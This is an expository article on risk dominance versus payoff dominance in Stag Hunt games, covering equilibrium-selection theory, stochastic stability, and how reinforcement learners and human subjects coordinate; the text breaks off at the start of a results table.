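# Risk dominance and payoff dominance among learning agents in multi-step Stag Hunts

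## The Stag Hunt, payoff dominance and risk dominance

In the Stag Hunt, two players choose at the same time, without a binding agreement, between a joint project and a solitary one. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hare is worth less than a share of the stag. A hunter who goes for the stag while the partner hunts hares gets nothing or takes a loss. The story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which a hunter leaves his post to chase a passing hare, with little concern that his companions lose the stag as a result. The philosopher David Lewis brought it into game theory in 1969, and it has since become a standard model of teamwork, public goods and mistrust between states.

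The Stag Hunt has two stable outcomes. In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked with two criteria for choosing between such outcomes. Payoff dominance favours the outcome that gives everyone a higher payoff. Risk dominance favours the outcome that is the better choice for players who are unsure what the others will do. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents improve by trial and error on a reward signal, have since built Stag Hunts in which reaching the stag takes many coordinated moves. They often use the language of risk dominance to explain why their agents settle for hares. Checking whether the criterion really predicts this takes both experiments and arithmetic, and the arithmetic starts with a small payoff matrix.

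### The game and its two equilibria

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) write the general game as follows, calling the solitary option "forage". The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | h, h | g, c |
| **Forage** | c, g | m, m |

They define the game as a Stag Hunt when h > c ≥ m > g. Hunting together gives the highest payoff (h), hunting alone gives the lowest (g), and foraging gives a payoff in between, which is at least as high when the partner hunts (c) as when both forage (m).

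A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Both hunting is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to foraging drops from h to c. Both foraging is an equilibrium too, because a player who switches to hunting drops from m to g. The mismatched outcomes are unstable: the lone hunter would rather forage, and the forager would rather join the hunt. (There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave it out of their analysis because learning pushes players away from it.)

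An equilibrium is payoff-dominant when it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. Here that is joint hunting, since h > m. But the concept of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to choose one of the two equilibria over the other. A player who deviates alone from either is strictly worse off, and van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey of solution concepts, that equilibria of this kind pass every stricter test of stability that theorists had proposed.

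### Risk dominance and the critical belief

A player who deviates alone loses h − c at the stag equilibrium and m − g at the forage equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten compare the equilibria by multiplying the two players' losses at each one, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game both players have the same losses, so stag is risk-dominant when (h − c)² > (m − g)², or equivalently when h − c > m − g.

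The connection with uncertainty comes out when a player puts a probability p on the partner hunting. Hunting then pays ph + (1 − p)g on average, and foraging pays pc + (1 − p)m. Hunting is the better choice when

p(h − c) > (1 − p)(m − g),

and the two options are equally good at the critical belief

p* = (m − g) / [(h − c) + (m − g)].

A player should hunt if they think the partner will hunt with probability above p*, and forage if they think the probability is lower. When p* is below 1/2, which happens exactly when h − c exceeds m − g, a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt or forage should hunt. The product rule and the critical belief therefore identify the same equilibrium as risk dominant.

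In Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments, joint hunting yields 2, foraging yields 1 whatever the partner does, and the payoff g for hunting alone varies. A player who deviates alone loses 2 − 1 = 1 from the stag equilibrium and 1 − g from the forage equilibrium, so p* = (1 − g)/(2 − g).

| Lone-hunt payoff g | Loss from leaving stag | Loss from leaving forage | p* | Risk-dominant equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
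| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | stag |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | neither (tie) |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | forage |
| −4 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 | forage |
| −9 | 1 | 10 | 10/11 | forage |

The risk-dominant equilibrium switches at g = 0. Stag is payoff-dominant throughout, because joint hunting pays 2 and joint foraging pays 1 in every row. Only g varies, and although neither player receives it at either equilibrium, it matters because players who are still unsure of each other may receive it before they reach one. As g falls, p* climbs towards 1 without reaching it, so hunting is always worthwhile for a player who is confident enough that the other will hunt.

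When the players' payoffs differ, each player has their own critical belief, and the product rule is equivalent to saying that stag is risk-dominant when the two critical beliefs sum to less than 1. Suppose one hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 2 by leaving the forage equilibrium, while the partner loses 3 and 1. Their critical beliefs are 2/3 and 1/4. The first hunter does better with stag only if the partner's probability of choosing it exceeds 2/3, but stag is still risk-dominant because the critical beliefs sum to 11/12. The product rule gives the same result, since the product of the losses is 3 for stag and 2 for forage.

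The product may look like an arbitrary choice of formula. Harsanyi and Selten showed that it follows from four conditions, which van Damme sets out:

- exactly one verdict holds in each game: one equilibrium, the other, or a tie
- in a symmetric game where the two players prefer different equilibria, the verdict is a tie
- making an equilibrium more attractive to one player never counts against it
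- two games in which the players have the same best replies to every belief get the same verdict

The last condition matters most. If we subtract 2 from each player's payoff in the matrix above whenever the partner hunts, joint hunting pays 0, foraging beside a hunter pays −1, and the other payoffs stay the same. The deviation losses don't change, so neither do p* and the risk-dominant equilibrium. But joint foraging, which still pays 1, is now payoff-dominant instead of joint hunting. Risk dominance depends only on what players lose by deviating, not on how much the pair would gain by moving together.

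Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) reached the same criterion by a different route in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. They proved that in two-player, two-action games, a small amount of noise in what players observe about the payoffs forces rational players onto the risk-dominant equilibrium. Van Damme's survey has a worked example. Joint hunting pays 4 and lone hunting pays 0. Foraging pays x if both forage and x + 1 if the partner hunts. Each player sees x with a slight error. Above x = 3, foraging is better whatever the partner does, and below x = 0, hunting is. If a player reads x as slightly under 3, the partner may well have a reading above 3 and be certain to forage, so foraging is better at this reading too. The same argument then applies to successively lower readings. Similar reasoning, starting from 0, makes hunting better at successively higher readings. The foraging and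 hunting ranges meet at a reading where the partner is equally likely to have seen a higher number and forage or a lower number and hunt. Hunting there is worth 2 and foraging is worth x + 1/2, so the boundary is x = 3/2, where the loss from deviating from joint hunting, 3 − x, equals the loss from deviating from joint foraging, x.

For games with more players or more strategies, Harsanyi and Selten needed a longer definition. They first construct a prior belief about what each player will do. They assume that the player thinks everyone else already knows which of two equilibria will occur, and that every degree of confidence the player could have in one or the other is equally likely. In a two-player Stag Hunt, each player hunts with probability 1 − p* under this prior. A "tracing procedure" then starts from best replies to the prior and gradually shifts weight from the prior to what the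 players actually plan to do, until the plans form an equilibrium.

The procedure agrees with the product rule in two-by-two games, but in other games the justifications for risk dominance can select different equilibria. Suppose three hunters must all take part to earn 1 each, and foraging yields x for certain. Harsanyi and Selten's definition selects the stag when x is below about 0.38, whereas the noisy-payoff argument, as van Damme reports it, selects the stag only when x is below 1/3. "Risk-dominant" has one agreed meaning only for two players with two options each, so anyone applying the term to a more complex game first has to say which two-by-two game represents it.

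### Why payoff dominance came first, and why Harsanyi dropped it

When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory gives priority to payoff dominance. Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that Harsanyi and Selten thought risk matters only when players are uncertain what the others will do. If one equilibrium is best for everybody, rational players can see that it is, which should remove the uncertainty. In van Damme's account, this assumes that players can count on collective rationality, whereas risk dominance requires only that individuals weigh their own prospects. Gold and Colman say Harsanyi and Selten regarded the assumption of collective rationality as a temporary workaround.

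The inference from "best for both" to "both will do it" is circular. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, illustrates this with a game that has no safe option. Two players get 6 each if both choose H, 3 each if both choose L, and nothing if they fail to match. Each player has a reason to choose H only if there is a reason to expect the other to choose H. Nearly everyone chooses H in practice, but that choice does not follow from the standard assumptions of rationality and common knowledge.

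Colman also rejects the obvious repair of assuming that the partner is equally likely to choose either action. If that assumption justified choosing H, a rational partner would work this out and choose H for certain, making the assumption false. The same objection is a problem for risk dominance, to the extent that risk dominance relies on even odds. The objection applies to perfectly rational players, but it is much weaker for a learning agent whose partner may really begin by acting at random.

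Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking before the game need not help the hunters coordinate. In his Stag Hunt, joint hunting gives each player 9, joint foraging gives each player 7, and a mismatch gives the forager 8 and the hunter 0. The deviation losses are 1 and 7, so p* is 7/8. A player who means to hunt wants the partner to hunt, and so does a player who means to forage, because a forager gets 8 if the partner hunts and 7 if the partner forages. Both will therefore propose hunting the stag, so the proposal carries no information about what the speaker intends and should not change the listener's belief.

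The argument depends on c being strictly greater than m. In the 2/1/g matrix, a forager gets 1 whatever the other player does and gains nothing by a false promise, so a promise could be informative there. Still, Aumann's example shows that an agreement on the better equilibrium is not always self-enforcing. Harsanyi and Selten conceded in the postscript to their book that players would reach that equilibrium reliably only if payoff dominance were part of their notion of rationality from the start.

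Harsanyi later abandoned the payoff-dominance principle. Gold and Colman trace the change to a footnote in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) and report that Aumann persuaded him. According to van Damme, Harsanyi proposed to make no payoff comparisons between equilibria, and to replace the pairwise risk comparisons of 1988 with a single comparison that picks out the least risky equilibrium directly. The new theory estimates the probability of each equilibrium from the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, and selects the most probable equilibrium.

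### A safe option can belong to the riskier equilibrium

Foraging in a Stag Hunt is always safe, in the sense that its worst case is better than hunting's, because the definition requires m > g. But foraging is risk-dominant only if m − g > h − c, which the definition does not require.

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, use a version that makes this plain. Joint hunting pays 1, lone hunting pays 0, and foraging pays x, somewhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the partner. The critical belief is simply x. With x = 0.9, a hunter needs to be 90% sure of the partner, and foraging is risk-dominant. With x = 0.3, foraging is every bit as independent of the partner as before, but it guarantees so little that a hunter with even odds should go for the stag, and the stag equilibrium is risk-dominant. At x = 1/2 the game is an exact tie. That tie is the 2/1/g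 matrix at g = 0 with all payoffs halved, so a researcher who picks the round numbers 2, 1 and 0 has picked a game in which risk dominance makes no prediction.

The same paper has an example at the other extreme, a bet that wins you 10,000 dollars if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you 90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting together is payoff-dominant, but the critical belief is 0.9, and van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first. In this example, the safe choice is also the risk-dominant one because the possible loss is so large.

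Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper shows how payoff dominance and risk dominance get mixed up. Their introduction calls joint foraging "the risk-dominant equilibrium" without qualification, although their own definition of a Stag Hunt admits games in which stag is risk-dominant, such as the 2/1/g matrix at g = 0.5. Their claim about where learners end up is more careful, since it applies when the payoff for hunting alone is low enough. Footnote 5 then reverses the test for risk dominance, so a reader who relied on it would label every game backwards. It says hunting is risk-dominant when p* is above 1/2, but hunting is risk-dominant when p* is below 1/2, because a high p* leaves hunting with the smaller share of beliefs. This looks like a slip, since the main text correctly has agents hunting when their belief exceeds p*, and the end of the same footnote correctly links the risk-dominant equilibrium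 with the larger basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning ends there.

### From a matrix to learning agents

A Markov game extends a matrix game over time. At each step the players observe a state, such as the positions of two hunters, a stag and some hares on a grid, and each picks an action. The joint action, sometimes together with chance, determines the rewards and the next state. A strategy is now a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in every state, and an equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing policy alone. "Hunt" and "forage" become patterns of behaviour that take many steps instead of single actions, and an agent can switch from one to the other partway through. The game doesn't specify h, c, m and g directly, so a researcher who wants p* has to derive them from the rules or estimate them from play, and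 the number of steps to the stag affects the answer.

Independent learners each maximise their own reward and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer also call this reactive training. It is the simplest way to train several agents at once, but it breaks the standard reinforcement learning assumption that the environment stays the same while the agent learns. The partner is learning too, so the value of hunting changes with the partner's behaviour. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if independent learners settle on deterministic strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, which in a Stag Hunt could be either mutual hunting or mutual foraging. They illustrate the process with agents that hold a belief about the partner, choose the best reply and adjust the belief after seeing what the partner did. If both agents start above p*, they hunt, see each other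 hunt and keep hunting. The same process keeps them foraging if both start below p*. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

Policy gradient methods hold no explicit belief about the partner. They adjust the parameters of a policy in the direction that raises expected reward, and they estimate that direction from sampled play. PPO, a common version, limits how far a single update can move the policy. In the 2/1/g matrix one can write the direction down exactly. Let an agent hunt with probability x, controlled by one parameter through the usual logistic function, and let the partner hunt with probability q. The slope of the agent's expected reward with respect to the parameter is

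x(1 − x)(2 − g)(q − p*).

The first three factors are positive, so the sign depends only on whether the partner currently hunts more or less often than p*. The critical belief is therefore also a threshold on the partner's actual behaviour. If both agents start by hunting half the time, the expected update moves them towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. When g = 0, the expected update is zero and the direction depends on sampling noise. In a grid world, however, a policy that moves at random may complete a hunt far more or less often than half the time.

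## Why noisy learning favours the risk-dominant equilibrium in one-shot games

Two policy-gradient learners who each begin by hunting half the time move, on average, towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. The strongest theoretical results about risk dominance hold for any starting point. In those results, players keep making occasional mistakes, which eventually lead them to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Game theorists proved the main results in the early 1990s, for simple learning rules in one-shot games that players face repeatedly.

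### Where starting beliefs lead without mistakes

Peysakhovich and Lerer's belief learners always hunt if both start with beliefs above p*, and always forage if both start below it. In the 2/1/g matrix with g = −1, p* is 2/3. If both starting beliefs are drawn at random between 0 and 1, both agents start above p* with probability 1/9 and below it with probability 4/9.

That leaves 4/9 for pairs with one optimist and one pessimist. The optimist hunts, sees the partner forage and loses confidence. The pessimist forages, sees the partner hunt and gains it. If the optimist's belief falls to p* first, both forage from then on, and if the pessimist's belief rises to p* first, both hunt. Suppose each belief moves by a small fixed fraction of the remaining distance, towards 1 after seeing a hunt and towards 0 after seeing a forage. The pair then ends up hunting when

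(optimist's belief) / p* > (1 − pessimist's belief) / (1 − p*).

This condition is demanding at p* = 2/3, because even an optimist who starts out certain can lead a partner to stag only if the partner's belief is above 1/2. The condition holds for an eighth of the mixed pairs. Including these, 1/6 of all starting beliefs lead to stag. At g = 0.5, where p* is 1/3 and stag is risk-dominant, the share is 5/6.

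The risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, but without noise, a pair that starts in the smaller basin stays there. In that case, p* predicts how often random starting beliefs lead to each equilibrium, but a confident pair can still hunt stag forever.

### Counting the mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium

Two papers published back to back in *Econometrica* in January 1993 changed this by adding mistakes that never stop. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which more successful strategies spread but random "mutations" keep occurring. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a survey of the literature that followed, gives a simple version. Every player meets every other player equally often. In each period, a player may get a chance to revise, and if so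 chooses the best reply to what the others are currently doing. With a small probability ε, a player takes the other action by mistake. If ε were zero, the population would end up all hunting or all foraging and stay there.

Take 100 players and g = −2, which makes p* equal to 0.75. A forager has a reason to hunt once at least 75% of the other 99 players are hunting, so a population of foragers needs 75 simultaneous mistakes before anyone would join in. A population of hunters can unravel after 25. (With exactly 75 hunters it could go either way. Each hunter sees 74 hunters among the other 99 players, just under the threshold, and each forager sees 75, just over it, so the outcome depends on who revises first.)

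If players err independently, the chance of 75 mistakes at once is of the order of ε^75, and the chance of 25 is of the order of ε^25. The ratio of the first to the second is about ε^50, which goes to zero as ε does. In the long run the population therefore spends nearly all its time foraging. Game theorists call foraging "stochastically stable" because the population still spends a positive share of its time there as mistakes become vanishingly rare. By the same reasoning, stag is stochastically stable whenever p* is below 1/2. Raising the payoff from joint hunting helps stag only by lowering p*, and in this matrix that payoff would have to rise from 2 to more than 4 for stag to become stochastically stable.

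*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) gives players less information. Each round matches one player for each role in the game, and each player best-replies to an incomplete sample of past play. Mistakes can build up in the record over successive rounds instead of all occurring at once. If players sample ten rounds and p* is 0.75, a forager must see at least eight hunts to switch to hunting, whereas a hunter needs to see only three forages to switch to foraging. Weidenholzer reports that this process also settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games. This setting is closer to that of two learning agents, whose record is the recent experience they train on.

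### Log-linear learning and the potential function

In these models every mistake is equally likely, but in log-linear learning, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. At each step one player, chosen at random, looks at the partner's current action and picks each available action with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). At β = 0 both actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best reply approaches 1.

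In a potential game, a single function of the joint action, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own reward whenever that player alone switches action. As the noise vanishes, log-linear learning in such a game selects the joint action with the highest potential, a classical result that Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) restate in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

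Every symmetric Stag Hunt has a potential, and it consists of the deviation losses:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | h − c | 0 |
| **Forage** | 0 | m − g |

Abandoning joint hunting lowers a player's payoff from h to c and lowers the potential by the same amount, h − c. Abandoning joint foraging lowers the payoff from m to g and the potential by m − g. The equilibrium with the larger deviation loss therefore has the highest potential, and in a symmetric game this is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

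The long-run probabilities follow from a balance between steps in opposite directions. Consider two joint actions that differ only in what one player does. When that player revises, the odds of choosing one action over the other are exp(β × the difference in reward), and the difference in reward equals the difference in potential. If each joint action has a probability proportional to exp(β × potential), the flow from the first to the second equals the flow back, and the same is true of every such pair. These probabilities therefore stay constant, and

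P(both hunt) / P(both forage) = exp(β[(h − c) − (m − g)]).

For g = −2 the deviation losses are 1 and 3, which gives the following shares of time.

| β | Both hunt | Both forage | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20.3% | 55.1% | 24.6% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 81.0% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 97.7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 99.97% | 0.001% |

Under log-linear learning, even two players favour foraging well before the zero-noise limit. When their payoffs differ, an exact potential exists only if the two deviation losses add up to the same total for both players. When it exists, its maximum is again at the equilibrium the product rule selects.

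### Uncertainty about the payoffs

Van Damme and Carlsson derive risk dominance from noisy observations of the payoffs, without learning or mistakes in play. In their Stag Hunt, joint hunting yields 1 and foraging yields a safe amount x. Their argument implies that hunters forage when they estimate x to be above 1/2 and hunt when they estimate it to be below 1/2.

The size of the error does not change this threshold. A hunter can be sure that x is very close to 0.6 and still forage, because the hunters lack common knowledge that x is below 1. Each hunter knows that it is, but cannot rule out that the other thinks it possible that the first thinks it possible, and so on for enough steps, that x is above 1 and hunting is pointless.

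The argument requires both players to estimate the same uncertain quantity. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with a case closer to Rousseau's story, in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting an unusually tempting hare. Suppose the safe option is normally worth 0.9 and the chance of temptation is 5%. A hunter who has met no such hare expects the partner to hunt with probability 0.95, which is above 0.9, so joint hunting remains an equilibrium even though foraging is risk-dominant. Joint foraging also remains an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't determine which of the two the players reach.

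The result is more an analogy than a prediction for reinforcement learning, because the argument starts from extreme payoffs at which one action is better whatever the partner does, and an agent that trains on one fixed matrix never encounters them. The result would apply more directly to agents that train across a wide range of payoffs and observe them imprecisely, because what they learn in games where foraging is clearly better could carry over to games with similar payoffs.

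### How long the selection takes

Stochastic stability describes the very long run, and *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) examines how long that is. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, it is so long that the prediction is nearly useless. Even the easy move in the 100-player example, from hunting to foraging, needs 25 mistakes in the same period. If every player revises each period and errs 1% of the time, that should happen about once in 10^27 periods, or about once in 77,000 at an error rate of 10%. A lower error rate makes the long-run prediction sharper, but the predicted outcome takes longer to arrive. In the meantime, as Ellison says, history largely determines play.

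Ellison's remedy was to let players interact only with neighbours. In this setup, the same 100 players are on a circle, each plays only the person on either side, and everyone starts by hunting. When one player forages by mistake, only half of each neighbour's opponents are still hunting. That is below the 75% that hunting requires, so a neighbour who revises will forage. The player who made the mistake still has two hunting neighbours and may switch back first. But once two adjacent players forage, each has a foraging neighbour and will keep foraging, so foraging can only spread. At a 1% error rate, at least one player makes that first mistake in about 63% of periods.

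Moving from foraging to hunting is much harder. A cluster of hunters in a foraging population shrinks from its edges, because a hunter at the edge also has only one hunting neighbour. If two adjacent foragers remain anywhere, foraging takes over again, so leaving it for good takes at least 50 mistakes. In Weidenholzer's analysis, when each player has k neighbours on each side, the expected wait for the risk-dominant equilibrium grows like 1/ε^k however many players there are. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, explains such speed more generally by noting that a population changes faster when it can move in small steps between intermediate steady states than when it has to make one large jump.

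The advantage of the risk-dominant equilibrium depends partly on players having fixed neighbours. Weidenholzer describes models in which players can move to another location instead of adapting to the people around them. Players then leave the places where others forage and gather where others hunt, so the population can settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

When two agents train only with each other, with no wider population or neighbours, one mistake can dislodge them from either equilibrium. How long this takes depends on how likely the mistake is. Under log-linear learning with g = −2, moving from joint hunting to joint foraging takes about 9 revisions on average at β = 1, 110 at β = 4 and 44,000 at β = 10. Moving in the other direction takes about 51 revisions at β = 1 and 330,000 at β = 4. These players react only to their partner's latest action, whereas a neural network that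 changes slightly after each batch of experience needs many mistakes in close succession before its policy shifts, much as Young's players need several mistakes in one sample.

### What changes with a deep reinforcement learner

The mistake-counting results assume that players best-reply except when they make mistakes, that mistakes continue at a small and steady rate, that players have two actions, and that play goes on for long enough. Of these assumptions, independent policy-gradient learners come closest to satisfying the first. They adjust gradually, whereas players in the models switch at once, but their expected update is in the direction of the best reply. This assumption matters because Weidenholzer reports that a randomly matched population can end up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium if players instead copy whoever has earned the most.

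The assumption about mistakes fits much less well. A policy-gradient agent explores by sampling from its own policy, so an agent that hunts 99.9% of the time forages about once in a thousand rounds, and that rate keeps falling as the policy settles. Researchers may also reduce exploration on a schedule. Such variation in the mistake rate can change which equilibrium is stochastically stable. Weidenholzer illustrates this objection, made by the economists Bergin and Lipman, with 101 players and a p* of 0.6, where leaving joint foraging takes 60 mistakes and leaving joint hunting takes 40. If foragers err at rate ε but hunters err at rate ε² because they are more content, the probability of leaving joint hunting is of the order of ε^80, compared with ε^60 for leaving joint foraging. Joint hunting then becomes stochastically stable, even though the payoffs are the same.

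Adding an action can also reverse the prediction, even if that action is worse than the others whatever the other player does. In another of Weidenholzer's examples, which goes back to Kim and Wong, two hunters get 4 each, two foragers get 3 each, and a hunter paired with a forager gets 0 while the forager gets 2. The deviation losses are 2 for hunting and 3 for foraging, so foraging is risk-dominant. Suppose a third action always gives its user −3W, and gives the other player −2W if they forage and −W if they hunt. In a population of 100 foragers with W above 294, one player taking this action by mistake makes hunting the best reply for everyone else. That single mistake is enough to move the population towards hunting, so foraging becomes the easier equilibrium to leave.

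The criterion extends to larger games through 1/2-dominance. A strategy is 1/2-dominant if it is the only best reply whenever opponents use it at least half the time, and Weidenholzer reports that mistake-counting selects such a strategy when one exists. Many games have none, and in the example above foraging is not 1/2-dominant because of the third action. This is a practical concern in grid worlds, where untrained agents spend much of their time neither hunting nor foraging.

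A matrix experiment can remove that problem by offering exactly two actions, but training still stops after a set number of updates, often with exploration already close to zero. Zhang and colleagues extend log-linear selection to Markov games, but they too assume noise that keeps every outcome reachable. For most deep reinforcement learners, the basin-of-attraction prediction is therefore the relevant one, and it depends on both p* and how often the agents hunt at the start. A pair that begins by hunting often enough can finish training at the stag equilibrium even when foraging is stochastically stable.

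## Tests in one-shot games with simulated learners and with people

A one-shot Stag Hunt gives the cleanest test of p* because the designer sets the four payoffs instead of estimating them from play. If gradient learners all start with even odds of choosing stag or forage, they should switch from settling on stag to settling on forage as p* passes 1/2. If their starting points vary widely, stag should become gradually rarer as p* rises.

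### Policy gradient from random starting points

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a limit on how often policy gradient reaches the stag. In their model, an agent's only parameter is its probability of hunting. Both agents draw their starting probability uniformly between 0 and 1, then repeatedly move it in the direction that raises their own expected reward. Theorem 1 covers games in which the loss from leaving the stag equilibrium is a fraction ε of the loss from leaving the forage equilibrium:

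h − c = ε(m − g), with 0 < ε < 1.

(Their paper writes a, b, d and c for h, c, m and g.) The probability of ending at stag is then at most

(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

In these games p* = 1/(1 + ε), so the theorem applies exactly when foraging is risk-dominant. The bound is 1 − p*² because the proof rules out only the pairs in which both agents start below p*. Those pairs end up foraging, and they occur with probability p*².

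The bound is generous because it counts every pair with one agent above p* and one below as a success. In this model, each agent's hunting probability changes in proportion to how far the partner's is above or below p*. With small steps, the difference between the two agents' probabilities therefore shrinks, while the distance of their average from p* grows. The pair reaches the stag if its average starting probability is above p* and forages if it is below. When p* is at least 1/2, the exact share of starting points that lead to stag is 2(1 − p*)².

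Tang and colleagues tested four games in which hunting together was worth 4, foraging beside a hunter was worth 3, and foraging together was worth 1. The payoff for hunting alone got worse from one game to the next.

| Lone-hunt payoff g | p* | Bound from Theorem 1 | Exact share in the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
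| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

If someone retrains pairs from new random starts until one learns to hunt the stag, the bound implies at least 51 attempts on average at g = −100, while the exact share implies about 5,200.

Tang and colleagues ran PPO with ten random seeds in each of these four games. The agents rarely reached the stag, and did so less often as g fell. That agrees with the theorem, but ten runs are too few to check rates this low. If the true rate were 9%, there would still be about a 39% chance that all ten runs missed the stag. PPO's starting points may also differ from those the theorem assumes. A neural network with small initial weights usually starts close to even odds, which is below p* in all four games, so its expected update would lead to foraging nearly every time. Since p* is never below 0.857 in these games, we can't tell from these runs what happens when p*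 is near 1/2.

By exact calculation, the share of starting points that lead to stag is 1 − 2p*² when p* is below 1/2. The share is 68% at p* = 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 32% at 0.6. It falls gradually through 1/2, where stag stops being the more likely outcome. The change is abrupt only if the starting points are bunched together. If both starting probabilities were between 0.45 and 0.55, every pair would reach stag at p* = 0.4 and none would at p* = 0.6.

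The share of starting points that lead to the stag equilibrium depends on the learning rule as well as on p*. At p* = 2/3, the gradient learners in this model reach it from 2/9 of starting points, and the belief learners of the previous section reach it from 1/6. Both shares are well below one half, as risk dominance suggests.

Peysakhovich and Lerer ran a similar test on their 2/1/g matrix, using policy gradient with random initial policies and averaging the play of many pairs at the end of training. They found that g affected how often pairs converged on joint hunting, and that selfish pairs did poorly. Most of their paper concerns agents that also value their partner's reward. Payoff dominance doesn't predict an effect of g, since stag is payoff-dominant at every value of g. Lowering g also makes the gradient steeper, but that by itself changes only the speed of learning.

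### Seven algorithms on an exact tie

At p* = 1/2 the criterion makes no prediction, and different algorithms gave very different results. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) compared seven algorithms on a Stag Hunt in which joint hunting pays 5, joint foraging pays 2, and a mismatch pays the forager 3 and the hunter 0. Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, because a player loses 5 − 3 = 2 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 2 − 0 = 2 by leaving the forage equilibrium, though the paper describes the game as high-risk and high-reward.

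| Method | How it learns | Final probability of hunting, mean of 30 runs (players 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DPG | policy gradient with a neural network | 1.00, 1.00 |
| PureNES | tries random changes to a policy and moves towards those that score well | 0.99, 1.00 |
| MGM-E-NES | PureNES, with scoring anchored to reference opponents kept from earlier generations | 0.99, 1.00 |
| OGDA | gradient steps that anticipate the next gradient | 0.60, 0.60 |
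| LOLA | gradient steps that account for the partner's learning | 0.47, 0.53 |
| Fictitious play | best reply to the partner's average past behaviour | 0.47, 0.47 |
| PSRO | builds a growing set of policies from approximate best replies | 0.23, 0.23 |

The spread between runs is about as large as it could be, so nearly every run ended with an agent always hunting or always foraging rather than mixing the two. OGDA's average of 0.60 therefore corresponds to about 18 stag runs out of 30, and fictitious play's 0.47 to about 14. Both are compatible with a fair coin, as expected from a tie with unbiased starting points. PSRO's 7 out of 30 is not, since a fair coin would give 7 or fewer only about 0.3% of the time. LOLA's two players have different averages, so at least a couple of its runs probably ended with one player hunting and the other foraging, which isn't an equilibrium.

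Three methods reached the stag every time. The comparison does not isolate why, partly because the starting policies also differed. Four methods started from the same random parameters, DPG used a standard neural-network initialisation, and the history-based methods followed their own conventions. Shi and colleagues suspect that this particular matrix suited DPG, which did not repeat its success in another coordination game. At a tie, p* favours neither action, so a small bias from the algorithm or its starting policy could be enough to decide all 30 runs. The results are therefore little guide to how the same algorithms would behave at p* = 0.8, and a 100% success rate on this matrix is not evidence that a method can overcome risk dominance.

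### Stag Hunts with human players

Economists have much more data on people. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) first pooled data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 subjects in 90 sessions. Subjects played the same two-by-two game repeatedly, changed partners between periods and could not talk beforehand. Dal Bó and colleagues measured each game by the "size of the basin of attraction of stag", which is 1 − p*.

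Cooper and colleagues concluded in 1992 that players always fail to coordinate on stag, while Schmidt and colleagues found in 2003 that players chose it more often than not. The pooled data contain both patterns. By the eighth period, most subjects chose stag in the two treatments where it was risk-dominant. Where it was not, the share choosing stag ranged from 0% to 90% across treatments and from 0% to 100% across sessions. So a group of people can settle on stag even when p* is above 1/2.

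p* still helped to predict how often. In the eighth period, subjects hunted significantly more in games with a lower p*, and once the analysis included p*, it made no significant difference whether stag was risk-dominant. A jump at 1/2 would have shown up as such a difference. In the first period the result was the reverse, with risk dominance significant and p* not. The pooled data are a weak test of the question, though, because 14 of the 18 treatments had foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium and most had a p* between 2/3 and 4/5. Some of the remaining variation may come from the designs. Among games with p* = 0.8, hunting was more common in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

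To cover a wider range, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment in which 70 students played sixteen Stag Hunts at once, over 15 periods, with a new partner each period. A player always got 90 points when both hunted and 60 when both foraged. The games differed in what a player got for hunting alone and for foraging while the partner hunted. The results are below, arranged by p*.

| p* | Lone hunter gets | Forager beside a hunter gets | Hunting, period 1 | Hunting, period 15 |
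|---|---|---|---|---|
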